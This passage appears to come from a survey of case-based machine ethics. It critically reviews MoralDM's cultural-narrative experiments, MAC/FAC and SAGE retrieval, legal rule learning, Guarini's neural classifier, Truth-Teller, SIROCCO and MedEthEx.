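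Dehghani responded by adding a rule that permits sacrifice for a greater good where the culture approves of it. With this rule, MoralDM matched the Iranian majority on all four scenarios. Dehghani wrote the rule to fit these answers, which is a reasonable way to develop a hypothesis but makes the match a weak test of it. The new rule also leads to the same choice as adding up benefits whenever sacrifice helps more people. Dehghani distinguishes the two by people's reasons, which the choices alone do not reveal.

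### Choices that follow familiar stories

The Iranian results raised the possibility that people take their moral precedents from stories they grew up with. In *The Role of Cultural Narratives in Moral Decision Making*, Dehghani, Sachdeva and colleagues (2009) tested this with 364 people in Iran, mostly in their late teens, and 48 American undergraduates. They had asked 199 Iranians for well-known moral stories in a pilot survey, and chose from the most popular.

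One was the legend of Pourya Vali, the greatest wrestler of his time. Before a match, he overhears his opponent's mother praying that her son will win and buy a house with the prize money. Pourya Vali loses on purpose. Participants never saw this story. Each read one of four variants with a new hero, Ali, and said whether he should win or lose:

- **Surface changed:** Ali plays ping-pong, and the opponent needs the money to get married.
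- **Structure changed:** Ali is a wrestler, but the mother wants the money for expensive clothes.
- **Both changed:** Ali plays ping-pong, and the mother wants expensive clothes.
- **Roles changed:** Ali is the challenger, and the champion's mother prays that her son will keep his title.

The Americans read similar versions with familiar names and sports. If people reason by analogy with the legend, Iranians should choose to lose more often when only the story's surface details change, and Americans should respond about the same way to every variant.

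A second set of variants came from the story of Hossein, a boy who died stopping a tank in the Iran–Iraq war. Dehghani's dissertation adds a third story, from an Iranian schoolbook, about a farmer who risks his life to warn a train of a rockfall. The table gives the percentage of people who chose the sacrifice.

| Story and group | Surface changed | Structure changed | Both changed | Roles changed |
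|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrestler, Iranians | 83 | 65 | 82 | 68 |
| Wrestler, Americans | 7 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Soldier, Iranians | 50 | 32 | 45 | 30 |
| Soldier, Americans | 33 | 17 | 25 | 22 |
| Farmer, Iranians | 83 | 56 | 47 | not used |
| Farmer, Americans | 46 | 37 | 48 | not used |

In all three stories, Iranians chose the sacrifice significantly more often when only the surface changed than when only the structure changed. No difference among the American groups was significant.

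The variants that changed both surface and structure fit the theory less well. Changing the structure should have made people less likely to choose sacrifice, but it hardly did in the wrestler and soldier stories. Dehghani and colleagues suggest that these variants reminded people of other Iranian stories that also praise sacrifice. Iranians who chose sacrifice in the wrestler story did mention other stories more often when both surface and structure had changed (31%) than when only the surface had (12%). The farmer story, which Iranian children all learn in the same version, produced the expected pattern.

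The answers to the soldier story may have a simpler explanation. In the English text, the structural change is that warning the commander would bring help from other units, so the boy would not need to die. In the Farsi text printed in Dehghani's appendix, the variant with only surface changes also mentions this help, and it is almost word for word the same as the variant with both changes. If the Iranians read these texts, that would explain why they answered the two variants in much the same way.

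The American comparison is also weaker than it looks. The 48 students were split among four versions, so each version had about 12 readers. Almost no American wanted the athlete to lose in any version, so changing the structure could hardly lower the figure. In the soldier story, the American percentage fell from 33 to 17 when the structure changed, nearly the same drop as among Iranians, but the group was too small to distinguish this from chance. The researchers' power analysis found that the full Iranian pattern would probably not have appeared even in a larger American sample. A smaller effect remains possible, and it could be explained without analogy, since paying for expensive clothes is a worse reason to lose than paying for a wedding.

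### Did the old stories guide the choices?

After choosing, participants said which story the dilemma reminded them of and how the two were alike and different. In the wrestler study, 92% of the Iranians who reported structural similarities to the legend had chosen sacrifice. Of those who reported structural differences, 71% had chosen to win. The theory predicts this pattern, but because participants had already chosen, they may have looked for similarities or differences that justified their choice.

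Being reminded of the legend seems to have made little difference to what people chose. When only the surface changed, 66% of Iranians named the legend, and 55% both named it and chose to lose. So about 83% of those who named it chose to lose, the same share as in the whole group. In ten of the 11 Iranian groups across the three stories, the figure for people who named the old story was within about five percentage points of the figure for everyone in the group. A story might still influence people who do not think to name it, but the results are equally consistent with a general respect for sacrifice that Iranians learn from many sources. Torabian, Chen and colleagues later returned to the question of how Americans and Iranians retrieve folktales from memory when they read an analogous story, in *Analogical Retrieval of Folktales* (2017).

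The large gap between the two countries may also be specific to dilemmas about heroic sacrifice. Yazdanpanah, Soltani and colleagues (2021) asked 25 people in Tehran to rate 150 everyday scenarios and concluded, in the words of their title, that *Iranian and American Moral Judgments for Everyday Dilemmas Are Mostly Similar*. Their sample was small, but everyday scenarios are closer to most of the decisions people face.

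### Giving the stories to MoralDM

Dehghani then put the three Iranian stories into MoralDM's library and ran it on the variants. When only the surface had changed, the program accepted the analogy and chose sacrifice. When the structure or the roles had changed, it rejected the analogy and chose whatever benefited the hero. Without the stories, it chose the hero's benefit in every variant, as the American majority did.

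Dehghani reports that MoralDM matched the Iranian results. It reproduced the direction of the main difference, but it would do worse if judged by agreement with the majority, as in the earlier experiments. MoralDM had the wrestler win when the structure changed, whereas 65% of Iranians wanted him to lose. It also disagreed with the majority in two other wrestler variants, one with changed roles and one with both changes, and in the farmer variant with a changed structure. That makes four disagreements in 11 variants, plus one variant in which the Iranians were evenly split.

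All the variants resembled the original story closely enough to pass the similarity threshold, and the matching process proposed the same heroic act in each, so comparing the stories did not by itself separate them. Hand-written moral rules determined when to accept the act by checking whether the hero's intention had the same moral value as in the original. One of these rules rejects a sacrifice that would harm Muslims. It fits the soldier variant with changed roles, in which a Serbian boy can die stopping a Bosnian convoy.

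## Searching a larger memory and merging similar cases

MoralDM compared each new dilemma with every solved one, which is easy with a dozen cases. With a collection the size of SCRUPLES, it would need about 32,000 structural comparisons for each new situation, mostly with unrelated stories. People are unlikely to do this when one story reminds them of another. In 2015, Blass and Forbus therefore added two existing programs to MoralDM. MAC/FAC selects a few stored cases to compare closely, and SAGE merges similar cases so that there are fewer to search.

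### A cheap search before a careful one

In *MAC/FAC*, Forbus, Gentner and Law (1994) wanted to explain why people recall look-alike stories more easily than analogous ones, even though they judge the analogous ones to be better matches, as with the stories about Karla the hawk. They also had to explain why people sometimes recall a story that shares only relations with the new one.

Their model's name stands for "many are called but few are chosen", according to an earlier paper also titled *MAC/FAC*. In the first of its two stages, the program reduces each case to a content vector, a list of how often each predicate occurs in it. To compare two cases, it multiplies their counts for each predicate and adds up the results (the dot product). This is quick enough to do for the whole library. The program passes on up to three of the highest-scoring cases, or fewer if the second or third scores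 well below the first. In the second stage, the Structure Mapping Engine (SME) compares these cases with the new one in full.

The first stage can miss the closest structural match, as the bomb cases show. In the ten-line encodings used earlier to illustrate SME's scoring, the patio case and the thrown-guest case have identical content vectors. Each contains one `bomb`, one `restaurant`, two `guest` statements, one `move`, one `kill` and so on, but the vector does not record who moves what. With plain counts, the dot product of the two vectors is 12, because the two guests in each case contribute 2 × 2 and the other eight predicates contribute 1 each. The train story shares only `threaten`, `move`, `kill`, `escape` and `cause` with the patio case, so it scores 5. Adding the causal explanation of the rescue made the train story the closer structural match, but here it only raises the scores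 to 15 for the thrown-guest case and 8 for the train story. If the library contained the thrown-guest case, the train story would probably never reach the second stage, where SME could select it.

People make the same mistake, so this is a success in a model of human memory, but it is a drawback in a program that has to find the right precedent.

### Merging cases into a generalisation

SAGE (Sequential Analogical Generalization Engine) processes cases one at a time. It uses MAC/FAC to find the stored case or generalisation most similar to the new case. If their similarity score is above a set threshold, SAGE merges them. Otherwise it stores the new case separately, and a later case may merge with it.

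A generalisation keeps every fact from every case in it. Where the corresponding things differ, as a bomb and a train do, SAGE replaces them with an abstract entity. It also gives each fact a probability, the share of the merged cases that contain it. When SME later compares the generalisation with a new case, it receives only the facts whose probability is above a cutoff. *Conclusion-Verified Analogical Schema Induction* (Blass and Forbus, 2022) sets the cutoff at 0.6 so that a fact found in two cases out of three is kept.

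Suppose SAGE receives the patio case, the train story, and then an invented case in which a flood is heading for a village. A warden on duty diverts the water, which saves the village but drowns two people on a farm. All three encodings use `move` for what the person does to the danger, and all include the judgment that the person should do it. The railway employee and the warden are on duty, but the person in the restaurant is not.

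| Fact | After two cases | After three cases |
|---|---|---|
| A danger threatens a larger group | 2/2 = 1.00 | 3/3 = 1.00 |
| Moving the danger causes a smaller group to die | 2/2 = 1.00 | 3/3 = 1.00 |
| Moving the danger causes the larger group to escape | 2/2 = 1.00 | 3/3 = 1.00 |
| The person should move the danger | 2/2 = 1.00 | 3/3 = 1.00 |
| The person is on duty | 1/2 = 0.50 | 2/3 = 0.67 |
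| The danger is a bomb | 1/2 = 0.50 | 1/3 = 0.33 |
| The danger is a train | 1/2 = 0.50 | 1/3 = 0.33 |
| The danger is a flood | | 1/3 = 0.33 |

After the third case, the bomb, the train and the flood all fall below the cutoff, and the pattern that the cases share remains. The fact that the person is on duty also remains, although it is a coincidence. A fourth case with an off-duty rescuer would lower that fact's frequency to 2/4 = 0.50 and remove it, but in a small library a coincidence like this can easily stay in.

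These probabilities measure how common a fact is, not how much it matters. If the thrown-guest case had arrived straight after the patio case and scored above the threshold, SAGE would have merged the two. The fact that harm is the means to the rescue would then have a probability of 0.50, and so would each of the two opposite verdicts. All three would fall below the cutoff, leaving a generalisation about bombs in restaurants that contains no verdict.

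### Eight confusable dilemmas

Blass and Forbus tested these programs on Waldmann and Dieterich's four pairs of stories. They left out MoralDM's other dilemmas because the right answer to all of them was to do nothing, so a program could do well by chance. Each of the eight dilemmas has three "matches", which fall on the same side of the doctrine of double effect, and four "confounds", which fall on the other side. One of the confounds is the other story in the dilemma's pair, which is nearly identical to it.

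For each dilemma, the researchers built a library from every possible subset of the other seven. That makes 127 libraries per dilemma, or 1,016 in all. They then tried four ways of finding a precedent:

- MAC/FAC searched the generalisations that SAGE had built.
- MAC/FAC searched the generalisations and the single cases together.
- MAC/FAC searched the single cases alone.
- SME compared the new dilemma with every stored case, with no search stage at all.

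If the best match led to a conclusion that contradicted facts the program already had, the program rejected that match and tried the next. After trying all the cases MAC/FAC had selected, the program could search the library once more, leaving out the cases it had rejected.

Searching generalisations alone was exactly as accurate as exhaustive matching at every library size. With all seven other dilemmas in the library, both methods were right every time, as was searching generalisations and cases together. But Blass and Forbus report in their supplementary material that accuracy with single cases rose to nearly 100% with four stored cases, then fell to 75% with seven.

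Much of the rise is simple combinatorics. None of the methods could answer correctly without at least one match in the library, and with one they nearly always did. The share of libraries that contain a match follows from the design of the experiment:

| Stored cases | Libraries per dilemma | Share with at least one match |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7 | 43% |
| 2 | 21 | 71% |
| 3 | 35 | 89% |
| 4 | 35 | 97% |
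| 5, 6 or 7 | 29 | 100% |

So larger libraries helped mainly because they were more likely to contain a usable precedent, and there is little sign that the program learned to use precedents better.

The later fall comes from the limit on searching. With four stored cases, two searches usually cover the whole library, so the program reaches the match even if the match ranks last. With seven, all four confounds are present and may rank above the matches. If each search returned three new cases, two searches would still cover six of the seven, including at least two matches. But MAC/FAC often returns fewer than three cases, partly because several of its best mappings can come from the same case. The program then runs out of searches while it is still rejecting confounds.

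Blass and Forbus expect accuracy with single cases to rise steadily as the library grows. They did not test this, and a larger library would also contain more cases that are misleadingly similar. The fall in accuracy is based on few trials. There are only eight ways to store seven of the eight dilemmas, so an accuracy of 75% means two failures.

With generalisations, the program also rejected fewer matches before finding a good one, and the number did not grow with the library as it did with single cases. This is probably because the generalisations left out details such as the bombs and trains, which could mislead the first stage of the search.

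### How much was left for analogy

The rules that Blass and Forbus run before each comparison already establish several facts about the new dilemma, including whether the harm is a means. Using that fact alone, a program with no library could get all eight dilemmas right with one rule: do nothing if the harm is a means, and act otherwise.

Each solved case also included a justification for its verdict. Blass and Forbus compare this to a parent explaining both a moral and the reason for it. In plain English, the justification for the patio case is that throwing the bomb is right because, among other things, it prevents a bad outcome and the harm it causes is not the means of doing so. Blass and Forbus write that their system followed double effect "without being given it explicitly". Nobody entered the general doctrine, but the justification entered with each solved case was an instance of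 it.

The consistency check accounted for much of the rest of the program's accuracy. Suppose the program tries to judge the patio case from the thrown-guest case. The mapping suggests that the harm on the patio is a means, but the rules have already failed to establish this, so the program rejects the match. Blass and Forbus acknowledge that the check left only two possible results, the right answer or no answer. This makes their baseline, exhaustive matching, less demanding than it looks, because it tries cases until one passes, and no case that passes can give a wrong answer. It should have been just as accurate if it had tried the cases in alphabetical order, regardless of similarity.

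The program still had to pair the parts of two stories correctly, and it learned from examples which verdict goes with which kind of harm. The finding about fewer attempts also matters for retrieval, because a search through a large memory has to reach a good case early. But the experiment gives little evidence that analogy can discover which difference between two cases matters morally, since rules had already identified that difference. Blass and Forbus call their results preliminary and suggest that a program might eventually learn those preparatory facts by generalisation too.

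The system also needs correct facts about the new case to ensure that it gives either the right answer or none. If a language system wrongly recorded the death on the patio as a means, the same check would reject the good precedents and accept the thrown-guest case.

### Learning legal rules from cases

Blass and Forbus later turned to law. Their paper *The Illinois Intentional Tort Qualitative Dataset* describes a collection of historical Illinois lawsuits about wrongs such as assault and trespass. People rewrote the facts in simple English, and a successor to EA NLU translated them into logical statements. The translations leave out the justifications, which explain how the facts lead to the court's conclusion, because these were too complex for the language system.

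Without those links, similarity scores were little use. Trespass is being on somebody else's property without permission or excuse. In one case, a motorcyclist rides into a bank's car park at night, hits a chain and dies. In another, a man destroys a fence that stands partly on his neighbour's land. The motorcyclist and the fence-destroyer are the trespassers, so they should correspond. SME instead matched details such as the deaths (the neighbour's father dies in the second case) and the fact that both plaintiffs owned something. At a merging threshold of just 0.1, SAGE merged only three of the 29 successful trespass claims. At 0.01 it merged more, but the generalisations often kept irrelevant facts, such as that people had been walking dogs.

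The 2022 paper addresses this problem by using the known conclusion to decide which cases to merge. The program hides the new case's conclusion, maps a stored case onto the remaining facts, and merges the two only if the mapping would have produced the hidden conclusion. To test the results, Blass and Forbus listed in advance the four or five facts needed to establish trespass. The new method built nine generalisations, of which four contained all the necessary facts and two lacked only one. Ordinary SAGE built five. None was complete, and one lacked a single fact. For assault and battery, the new method produced no more complete generalisations than ordinary SAGE.

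In *Analogical Reasoning, Generalization, and Rule Learning for Common Law Reasoning* (2023), Blass and Forbus used these generalisations to decide 100 cases, holding out each in turn, and compared three approaches. The first, direct analogy, copies the conclusion of the best-matching case or generalisation. The second matches the new case with a generalisation of successful claims and finds nobody liable if too many of the generalisation's facts are missing from the case. The third turns each generalisation into a rule by replacing the abstract entities with variables, making the frequent facts conditions and making the legal conclusion the result. A coincidence that survives merging therefore becomes a condition, so a rule made from the three rescue cases above would apply only to people on duty.

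A correct finding of liability had to state who did what to whom. The table shows how many cases each approach got right with its first answer.

| Approach | All 100 cases | 71 with liability | 29 without |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct analogy | 17 | 14 | 3 |
| Counting missing facts, none allowed | 28 | 2 | 26 |
| Counting missing facts, two allowed, lenient marking | 41 | 20 | 21 |
| Learned rules | 47 | 23 | 24 |
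| No rules at all | 29 | 0 | 29 |

The last row is a calculation, not one of the experiments. A case without liability counts as correct whenever none of the learned rules applies, so an empty rulebook would get all 29 of these cases right, one more than the strict version of the second approach got right overall. The learned rules beat the empty rulebook, and they beat direct analogy on cases where somebody was liable, but they got only about a third of the successful claims right. LegalBERT, a small language model trained on legal text, scored 33 when choosing from four possible answers, where guessing would score about 25.

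Blass and Forbus suggest that the rules had an advantage because the program tries all of them, while the analogical methods start with one generalisation and may pick the wrong one. When they changed direct analogy so that the program checked each answer against the court's decision and could try up to six times, the score rose from 17 to 46. This check is impossible for an undecided case, but the result shows how much a reliable check helps. The program in the bomb experiment had such a check, and rules had supplied the facts it needed.

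Single cases were also more useful than the earlier experiment suggested. Direct analogy got 17 cases right the first time, and 11 of those answers came from a stored case that had never merged with another. Real lawsuits vary more than four pairs of matched dilemmas, so a precedent that resembles nothing else in the library may be the only relevant one.

### Whether comparing cases requires principles

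Once a generalisation has been turned into a rule, we can ask whether the comparison depended on a rule all along. Philosophers have debated a version of this question for decades. Generalists think morality is best understood in terms of principles, and particularists deny it. The dispute is partly about what a principle is for. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Particularism and Moral Generalism* (2016) distinguishes standards, which explain why an act is right or wrong, from guides, which help people decide what to do. "Buy low and sell high" explains success on the stock market but is nearly useless as advice. Someone who judges by comparing cases may use no principle as a guide, even though a standard might explain why the judgements are correct.

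Jonathan Dancy, the best-known and most radical particularist, argues from the holism of reasons, the view that a feature can count for an act in one situation and against it, or not at all, in another. In the encyclopedia's example, being funny is often a reason to make a remark, but if the remark is also offensive, the humour may be no reason at all. If every morally relevant feature can behave like this, even a modest principle such as "killing always counts against an act" looks doubtful. On this view, a good judge sees what matters in each case, much as one sees that a friend is annoyed.

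This would be a problem for SAGE. A hundred stored cases in which somebody rightly makes a funny remark would produce a generalisation in favour of funny remarks. If none of the remarks was offensive, the generalisation would contain nothing about offence. If two or three were, that fact would fall below the cutoff, though a particularist would say that such a rare fact can decide the case.

Generalists reply that reasons can depend on context and still follow a pattern. A longer principle could state when humour counts and what cancels it. They also doubt that judging by perception rules out principles, because fluent speakers can hear that a sentence is ungrammatical without working through the rules of grammar. Some argue that people could not judge new situations reliably unless a limited number of features mattered in regular ways. Others, sympathetic to particularism, accept principles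 with exceptions, such as that lying is wrong in normal conditions. A generalisation with a probability attached could fit this view, provided something else could recognise abnormal conditions.

Legal scholars have a similar dispute about precedent. *Analogy, Expertise, and Experience* holds that lawyers' analogies embody categories that come from legal training and experience. If so, a lawyer could see that two cases are alike without stating a rule, though seeing the likeness would depend on what the lawyer has learned. *AArm Wrestling* compares an analogical account of precedent with a rule-based one and concludes that the better choice depends on what a theory of legal reasoning is supposed to achieve.

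### A neural network trained on killings

Dancy suggested that artificial neural networks might show how somebody could learn right from wrong without moral rules. A network adjusts the strengths of its internal connections until its answers fit the examples, and nobody enters a principle. In a 2013 paper, the philosopher Guarini looked inside such a network to find out whether it worked without principles.

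Guarini's Moral Case Classifier takes short descriptions in which Jack or Jill kills the other or allows the other to die. The descriptions include six possible motives, such as revenge, and eight possible consequences, such as saving many innocent lives. The network processes one phrase at a time and should output a value close to 1 if the act is permissible and close to −1 if it is not. Guarini trained it on 59 cases and tested it on another 267.

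Some of the cases resemble a thought experiment by the philosopher Judith Jarvis Thomson. In it, you wake up connected to a violinist who needs your kidneys for nine months and will die if you disconnect yourself. Thomson argued that if you may walk away, abortion is also permissible when a pregnancy results from rape, because in both cases someone has forcibly made one life depend on another. Guarini trained the network to classify letting someone die to escape an imposed burden as acceptable, and killing for the same purpose as unacceptable. It classified all the test cases of both kinds this way.

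The network represented permissible and impermissible cases as more similar than its verdicts suggest. Before it produces an answer, 24 internal units represent each case as 24 numbers, or a point in 24-dimensional space. Guarini examined a case of killing to escape a burden and found that it lay nearer to the permissible cases than to the impermissible ones, using a measure of distance that allows for the shape of each cluster. The network still judged it impermissible.

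To explain this, Guarini tested the features separately. Given only that Jack kills Jill, the network classified the act as impermissible. When an unfamiliar symbol replaced the verb and the result was freedom from an imposed burden, it classified the act as permissible. Guarini concludes that, in the network, killing counts against an act and escaping a burden counts in its favour. Escape has more weight in the internal representation, and killing has more weight in the final answer. If the network processed "killing to escape a burden" as a single unit, it would be hard to explain why the case lay so near the permissible ones.

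This is a fair challenge to Dancy's suggestion, since a network can evidently learn something like principles that nobody gave it. But the distance result depends on the choice of measure, as Guarini acknowledges. Guarini also trained the network to give a verdict on each description as its phrases arrived, which may have encouraged it to treat features separately. And results from a network trained on one person's verdicts about Jack and Jill can't show whether morality itself has principles.

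The network also reverses SME's order. SME first scores similarity from the form of the descriptions, and a verdict follows. The network came to group similar cases as a by-product of learning the verdicts, without Guarini specifying which cases were alike. Blass and Forbus's method for the trespass cases falls between the two, since SME proposes the correspondences and the known conclusion determines which ones to keep.

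Guarini takes a position between the two camps. In an earlier paper, *Particularism, Analogy, and Moral Cognition*, he doubts that Dancy's view can explain how one case can be more or less similar to another. The 2013 paper proposes that a feature may always count in the same direction while its weight varies with the circumstances. A useful standard then has to be short enough to reason with, but it need not specify how much the feature counts each time. In Guarini's example, a bank robber who plans in detail how to kill the tellers makes the killing worse, whereas an army defending its country may make killing less bad by planning to keep it within the laws of war. SAGE would record planning as equally common in both cases, and its probabilities cannot show that planning makes one killing worse and the other less bad.

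## Comparing cases by the reasons for and against

A system can capture the moral significance of a fact such as planning by storing what it is a reason for in each case. Each case then lists the reasons for each option, and a program compares the lists. Researchers have used such comparisons to write advice for people, learn general principles and work out which verdicts earlier decisions still allow.

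### Two dilemmas about telling the truth

Truth-Teller, which McLaren and Ashley (1995) describe in *Case-Based Comparative Evaluation in TRUTH-TELLER*, compares pairs of dilemmas about honesty. In one pair, Victor, a young lawyer, must decide whether to tell a client that he has never handled the kind of complicated transaction the client needs. Terry, who coaches a children's baseball team, learns in mid-season that his star player, Sammie, is three months too old to play, and must decide whether to keep quiet.

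A person encodes each dilemma by hand, recording who is involved, how they are related, what the main character could do and the reasons for each option. These are the reasons in the two encodings:

| | Victor | Terry |
|---|---|---|
| For telling | the client's right to information about the service; the client's right to know about his inexperience; avoiding some unknown harm to the client; goodwill that may benefit Victor later | setting the children an example of honesty; enforcing the rules of the game |
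| For silence | money; professional standing | a competitive advantage; sparing Sammie distress |

The program first matches the reasons in one case with those in the other. Two reasons match if they are identical or share an ancestor in a hierarchy with four general reasons at the top: fairness, veracity, producing benefit and avoiding harm. The client's rights match the rules of the game because both fall under fairness. Setting an example for children has no counterpart in Victor's case, so the program marks it as a difference.

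It then labels each reason by how critical the consequences are, whether it is altruistic, whether an ethical principle supports it, and how much trust and duty the relationship involves. One reason is stronger than another if its consequences are more critical, or if it rates higher on at least one of the other labels and lower on none of them. Fairness is a stronger reason in Victor's case because a client relies on a lawyer more than opposing players rely on a coach.

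The program then selects which similarities and differences to present and writes them up in English. The text for this pair begins with the reasons the two men share, then gives the ways in which each man has a stronger reason to tell than the other. Victor has a stronger reason because of his duty to his client. Terry has a stronger reason because children may follow his example, because the advantage of fielding Sammie is probably small, and because his reasons for telling are all principled and unselfish, while Victor also hopes for future business. The program does not decide what either man should do.

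What the program selects depends on the pair of cases. When it compares Victor with Josh, whom a murderer has asked for the address of an ex-wife, it classes the dilemmas as hard to compare because a life is at stake in only one of them. It explains that difference but does not argue that either man has the better case for honesty.

Truth-Teller can describe a difference between cases that a similarity score would not show, but it sometimes omits relevant reasons. Its published comparison of Victor and Terry gives only one point to support the argument that Victor has more reason to tell the truth than Terry. It leaves out Sammie's distress and the possible harm to Victor's client, two encoded reasons that would have strengthened the argument.

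Five professional ethicists graded the program's comparisons of 20 randomly chosen pairs, along with two comparisons written by people. They knew that the set was mixed but not which texts were which. The average grades, out of 10, were:

| | Reasonableness | Completeness | Sensitivity to context |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truth-Teller, 20 comparisons | 6.3 | 6.2 | 6.1 |
| People, 2 comparisons | 8.2 | 7.7 | 7.8 |
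| Truth-Teller, Victor compared with five others | 6.7 | 6.9 | 7.0 |

Two of the program's texts scored higher than one of the human texts on all three measures. However, McLaren and Ashley acknowledge that two human texts are a very small sample and that they were about different pairs of cases. The researchers had also asked the ethicists to grade the texts like undergraduates' short answers, so a 6 means a passable student answer. Several ethicists complained that the program never considered how different facts would change a dilemma. Some also doubted the more abstract matches, such as treating professional standing and money as the same kind of benefit.

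### Engineering cases and a code of ethics

Truth-Teller needs a person to choose the two cases and list the reasons in each. McLaren's next program, SIROCCO, starts from a description of what happened and searches for relevant precedents among the decisions of the National Society of Professional Engineers (NSPE) ethics board. According to NSPE, the board has seven members and has published more than 650 opinions. The board applies a code of ethics whose provisions are mostly very general. For example, the code requires engineers to hold public safety "paramount" but doesn't specify what that involves when a client would prefer that the engineer say nothing.

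McLaren and Ashley presented an early version of SIROCCO in the conference volume *Case-Based Reasoning Research and Development* (Althoff, Bergmann and Branting, 1999). Their main example is the board's Case 92-6. A technician takes samples from drums on a client's land and suspects hazardous waste, which the firm would have to report to the authorities. His supervisor, Engineer B, tells him only to document the samples. The client brings the firm other business, so Engineer B merely mentions "questionable material" and suggests removing it. The board decided that the duty to the public overrode the duty to the client, and that Engineer B should have been more forthright.

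SIROCCO's event language has 70 types of actor and object, 190 types of action or state and 11 ways to relate events in time. The person who enters a case writes it as a numbered chronology and marks the conduct in question. Part of Case 92-6, in simplified wording, looks like this:

```
6   technician believes [samples may be hazardous]     after 5
9   technician informs engineer of 6                   after 6
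10  engineer instructs technician to record samples    after 9
11  engineer gives client limited information          after 10     QUESTIONED
12  engineer does not inform client of 6               part of 11   QUESTIONED
```

The order of events matters morally, because if the technician had spoken up only after Engineer B talked to the client, Engineer B would have had nothing to conceal.

For a decided case, the person also records which code provisions the board applied and links each one to the facts that led the board to apply it. An entry for Case 92-6 might link the provision on public safety to lines 6, 9 and 12. Over many cases, these links provide a set of concrete examples for the general word "paramount". *Extensionally Defining Principles and Cases in Ethics* (McLaren, 2003) calls this defining a principle extensionally, by its instances. McLaren considers it difficult or even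 impossible to define a principle precisely enough to apply it by deduction.

Retrieval has two stages, like those of MAC/FAC, and the first again multiplies the counts of each type of event. For Case 92-6 and Case 89-7, a relevant precedent, the calculation is:

| Type of event | Case 92-6 | Case 89-7 | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| hires the services of | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| knows | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| informs that | 2 | 2 | 4 |
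| instructs to | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| provides limited information to | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Total | | | 10 |

This score ranks Case 89-7 fourth among the 63 other cases, but the arithmetic is less sensible than the result. The total doesn't include danger, because the count for Case 92-6 leaves out events nested inside somebody's beliefs or knowledge, where the hazard appears. The count also treats telling and concealing as the same event, although the board's decision depended on the difference. One of the two "informs" in Case 92-6 is line 12, where the engineer does *not* inform the client.

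The slower second stage is meant to make such distinctions by comparing the structure of the selected cases, concentrating on the most critical facts, their order and the types of people involved. The links between code provisions and facts help identify the critical facts.

McLaren and Ashley tested the first stage on 64 cases before the second was finished. To decide which cases were truly relevant to one another, they used the board's own citations:

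overlap = (2 × shared code provisions + closeness through cited cases) / 3

Both quantities run from 0 to 1. The second is 1 if one case cites the other directly and ½ if both cite the same third case. For each case, the program retrieved ten others, and the researchers measured what share of the most relevant cases it had found. However strictly they defined relevance, the program did significantly better than random selection, which would find about 16% on average. Matching exact types of event generally worked at least as well as matching broader categories. But no other case contained the two most important events in one short case, so exact matching found none of its relevant precedents, while a broader method found them all.

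In the later study, McLaren compared the full program with a version that lacked the information linking provisions to facts. The full program was better at predicting which provisions and past cases would be relevant to a new problem. It also outperformed a program that searched the full text of the cases. This is good evidence that recording why a provision applied makes a case more useful as a precedent. However, the study judged relevance by what the board cited, so suggesting a useful precedent that the board had overlooked would count as an error.

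McLaren and Ashley (2011), in *Can temporal representation and reasoning make a difference in automated legal reasoning?*, report that an evaluation did not show that the time relations helped retrieval. They still think the approach could be useful for legal stories. A temporal relation may matter a great deal in judging one case but do little to identify similar ones.

Entering a case is slow even with a guided web form. ProEthica, a recent successor, uses language models to extract the components of engineering cases.

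### Learning a principle from scored duties

In *Machine Ethics* (Anderson and Anderson, 2007), the computer scientist Michael Anderson and the philosopher Susan Leigh Anderson argue that a machine can derive a general principle from correct judgements about decided cases and then use it to guide its own behaviour. They start from what the philosopher W. D. Ross called prima facie duties, which bind a person unless a weightier duty overrides them. Ross gave no formula for deciding which duty is weightier, and the Andersons try to have a program learn one from examples.

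Their program MedEthEx, built with Chris Armen, deals with a single type of dilemma, in which a patient refuses a recommended treatment and a health worker must either accept the refusal or try again to change the patient's mind. The relevant duties are avoiding harm, doing good and respecting the patient's autonomy. A person scores each option on each duty, from −2 for a serious violation to +2 for full satisfaction. The program then works with the differences between the two options' scores.

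Suppose a patient refuses a very beneficial treatment because of a mistaken belief, and the options are to try again to persuade her or to accept her refusal. For doing good, trying again scores +2 and accepting scores −2, a difference of 4. For respecting autonomy, trying again scores −1 because it intrudes slightly on hers, and accepting scores +1 because her choice is only partly autonomous, a difference of −2. The table shows the differences for this invented case and three others, with the score for accepting subtracted from the score for trying again.

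| Case | Avoiding harm | Doing good | Autonomy | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: mistaken refusal, great benefit at stake | 0 | 4 | −2 | try again |
| B: mistaken refusal, some harm and some benefit at stake | 2 | 2 | −2 | try again |
| C: mistaken refusal, some benefit at stake | 0 | 2 | −2 | accept |
| D: fully informed refusal, great harm and benefit at stake | 4 | 4 | −3 | accept |

The learning method, inductive logic programming, searches for logical conditions that fit the examples. Here the conditions are minimum differences. No single set of minimums works, because any set low enough to include both A and B would also include C. Two sets are enough:

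```
try again if   autonomy ≥ −2  and  avoiding harm ≥ 1
or if          autonomy ≥ −2  and  doing good ≥ 3
otherwise accept
```

In words, the health worker should try again if the refusal is not fully autonomous and accepting it would either cause harm or forgo a great benefit. The Andersons reported a very similar principle for MedEthEx. It ranks the options without giving the duties fixed weights, so no benefit, however large, justifies pressuring a fully informed patient.

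This method uses opposite verdicts well. SAGE might merge B and C, but this method uses the difference between them to show that harm matters.

Four cases are still too few to settle the rule. A rule requiring a difference of 2 for avoiding harm would fit them equally well, but would give the opposite answer for a patient whose differences were 1, 2 and −2. Someone could also choose the scores to produce a particular verdict. Case D's autonomy score differs by one point because somebody decided that the patient's refusal was fully autonomous, and that point decides the verdict.

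GenEth, the Andersons' later system, extends the method to other kinds of dilemma. An ethicist enters cases on which there is general agreement and identifies the features that matter in each, so the list of duties can grow. If two cases have identical scores but opposite verdicts, the ethicist has to add a feature or use a finer scale to distinguish them. The program then learns a principle that fits all the cases.

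The Andersons defend general principles on the practical ground that a robot may have to choose among so many actions in so many situations that nobody could list the right answer to each. McLaren's objection to precise principles came from a different kind of problem. The engineering board's cases range from gifts and plagiarism to public safety, and its code was never meant to work as a formula. MedEthEx only had to choose between two options in one type of dilemma, which makes a compact principle much easier to find.

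### Precedent as a constraint

Courts follow precedents without first extracting a complete principle from them. Building on a proposal by Grant Lamond, the philosopher John Horty has developed a formal account of how this could work (*Closing the Loop*, 2026). In 2022, Ilaria Canavotto and Horty proposed the same approach for machine ethics, in which decisions about particular cases would gradually build up a body of norms.

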